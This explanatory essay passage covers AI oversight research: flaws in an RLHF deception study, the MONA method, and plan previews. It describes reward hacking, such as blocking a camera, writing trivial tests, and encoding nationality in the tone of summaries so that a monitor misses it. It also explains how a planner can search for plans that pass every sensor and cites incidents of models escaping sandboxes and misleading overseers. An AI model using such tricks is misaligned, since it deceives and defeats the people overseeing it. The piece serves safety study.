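The study was later found to have serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that its code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model's input didn't include the story. So the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

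When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the mismatch between reward and correctness disappeared. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not rerun the human study. They also found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been too long for the model's input.

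The original results are therefore poor evidence that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are still relevant to previews, because a reward model that scores an argument without the story is in much the same position as an owner who judges the footage without seeing the room. In both cases, the judge lacks the information needed to tell a good result from a merely convincing one, so training can make results more convincing without making them better. The comparison is imperfect, because the vault's world model contains the missing fact, while Wen and colleagues' language model usually lacked it. The later result also suggests giving the judge that information before using the judgement as a reward.

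Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The office manager is a user too, so if the agent's developer trains it on her clicks of "approve", her case is more like those products than like a laboratory with paid judges.

### MONA: approving a step for its expected value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose changing what the agent learns from. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that maximise the reward for this step and all later ones:

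rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ sets how much later rewards count. An early action that disables a camera can therefore pay off many steps later. MONA rewards each action only with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that would earn reward later unless the overseer judges the preparation itself useful.

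Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a game close to the vault, Camera Dropbox. An agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ends when a camera sees the box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, the game continues and it can push both boxes in. Suppose that the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25. The intended route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the trick earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so ordinary training favours the trick. (The step counts are invented.)

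The MONA agent did not learn to block the camera. Its approval scores came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which is an unusually good overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the scores, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. If it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera, but even with large errors they could find a horizon long enough for the task and short enough to prevent the blocking.

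The other experiments used language models. In one, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass, and its measured reward rose while its programs got worse. An agent trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. A preview has the same weakness if the agent chooses which checks to show, because it can pick ones that a bad plan would pass.

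In the third experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances as worrying. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

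### What MONA costs, and a conflict with previews

The loan experiment also shows a drawback of MONA, because the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary one. The ordinary agent's extra score came from behavior the designers wanted to prevent, but MONA would also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that experts at first took for a mistake. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

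MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. An agent still gains if one misleading explanation persuades the overseer to approve a bad action. If the agent submits a whole plan and its preview as one step, most of what could go wrong on an approval screen is a single-step trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on simulated outcomes. After the agent wrote a loan summary, a fixed copy of a model made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again. They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The fifth is to let the agent finish the task in a simulator and then judge the result, which is essentially a plan preview with the reviewer's verdict as the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the box game, likewise warns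 that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

This seems to contradict He and Lim's argument that people should see outcomes because these are easier to judge than actions. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues that shows overseers simulated outcomes to discourage answers that merely please the user. Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of the judgement. Seeing the outcome may help the office manager stop a bad plan, but if her verdict is then used to train the agent, the agent can learn which outcomes look good to her.

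A developer could ask her to rate the written steps first, train only on that rating, and then show her the preview so she can decide whether to run the plan. Nobody has tested this arrangement. It also wouldn't protect the vault's owner, whose search program looks for videos that people will like each time it plans, even if it never learns from her decisions.

### Are planners too weak, or sensors too many?

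A sceptic can reply that today's agents are too weak to fool a well-designed set of sensors, or that the owner can simply add more sensors. The second point holds for much office work. Opening one of the finance spreadsheets would show that it was empty, and a program could open every file in the folder.

Extra sensors are less protective when the planner can take them into account. Suppose five independent checks each miss 20% of harmful plans, so that only 0.032% (0.2⁵) get past all five. A planner that searches 10,000 harmful plans for ones that pass every check would still find about three. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than their own AI finds ways around them. Keeping some checks out of the search, such as a separate simulator used only for the preview, would remove much of the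 planner's advantage.

The claim that agents are too weak needs more qualification than it did in 2021. The Camera Dropbox agent was a very simple program that learned to block the camera because it could practise. An agent would need far more skill to find such a trick in an unfamiliar building from predictions alone. Agents now have some of the relevant skill. Finke and colleagues cite a 2026 report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most expert people. They also cite incidents in which models under evaluation escaped their restricted environments, broke into other organisations' systems and misled their overseers.

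Those incidents make it hard to dismiss deception of overseers as a problem only for systems far in the future. But neither they nor the studies described here show an agent using a learned world model to find a plan with a deceptive preview. The detection results also give the sceptic some support, because current detectors recognise most reward tampering when they can read the agent's reasoning and commands. The vault's owner has only the video, so it would help her to have such a detector read the plan and the agent's reasoning first.
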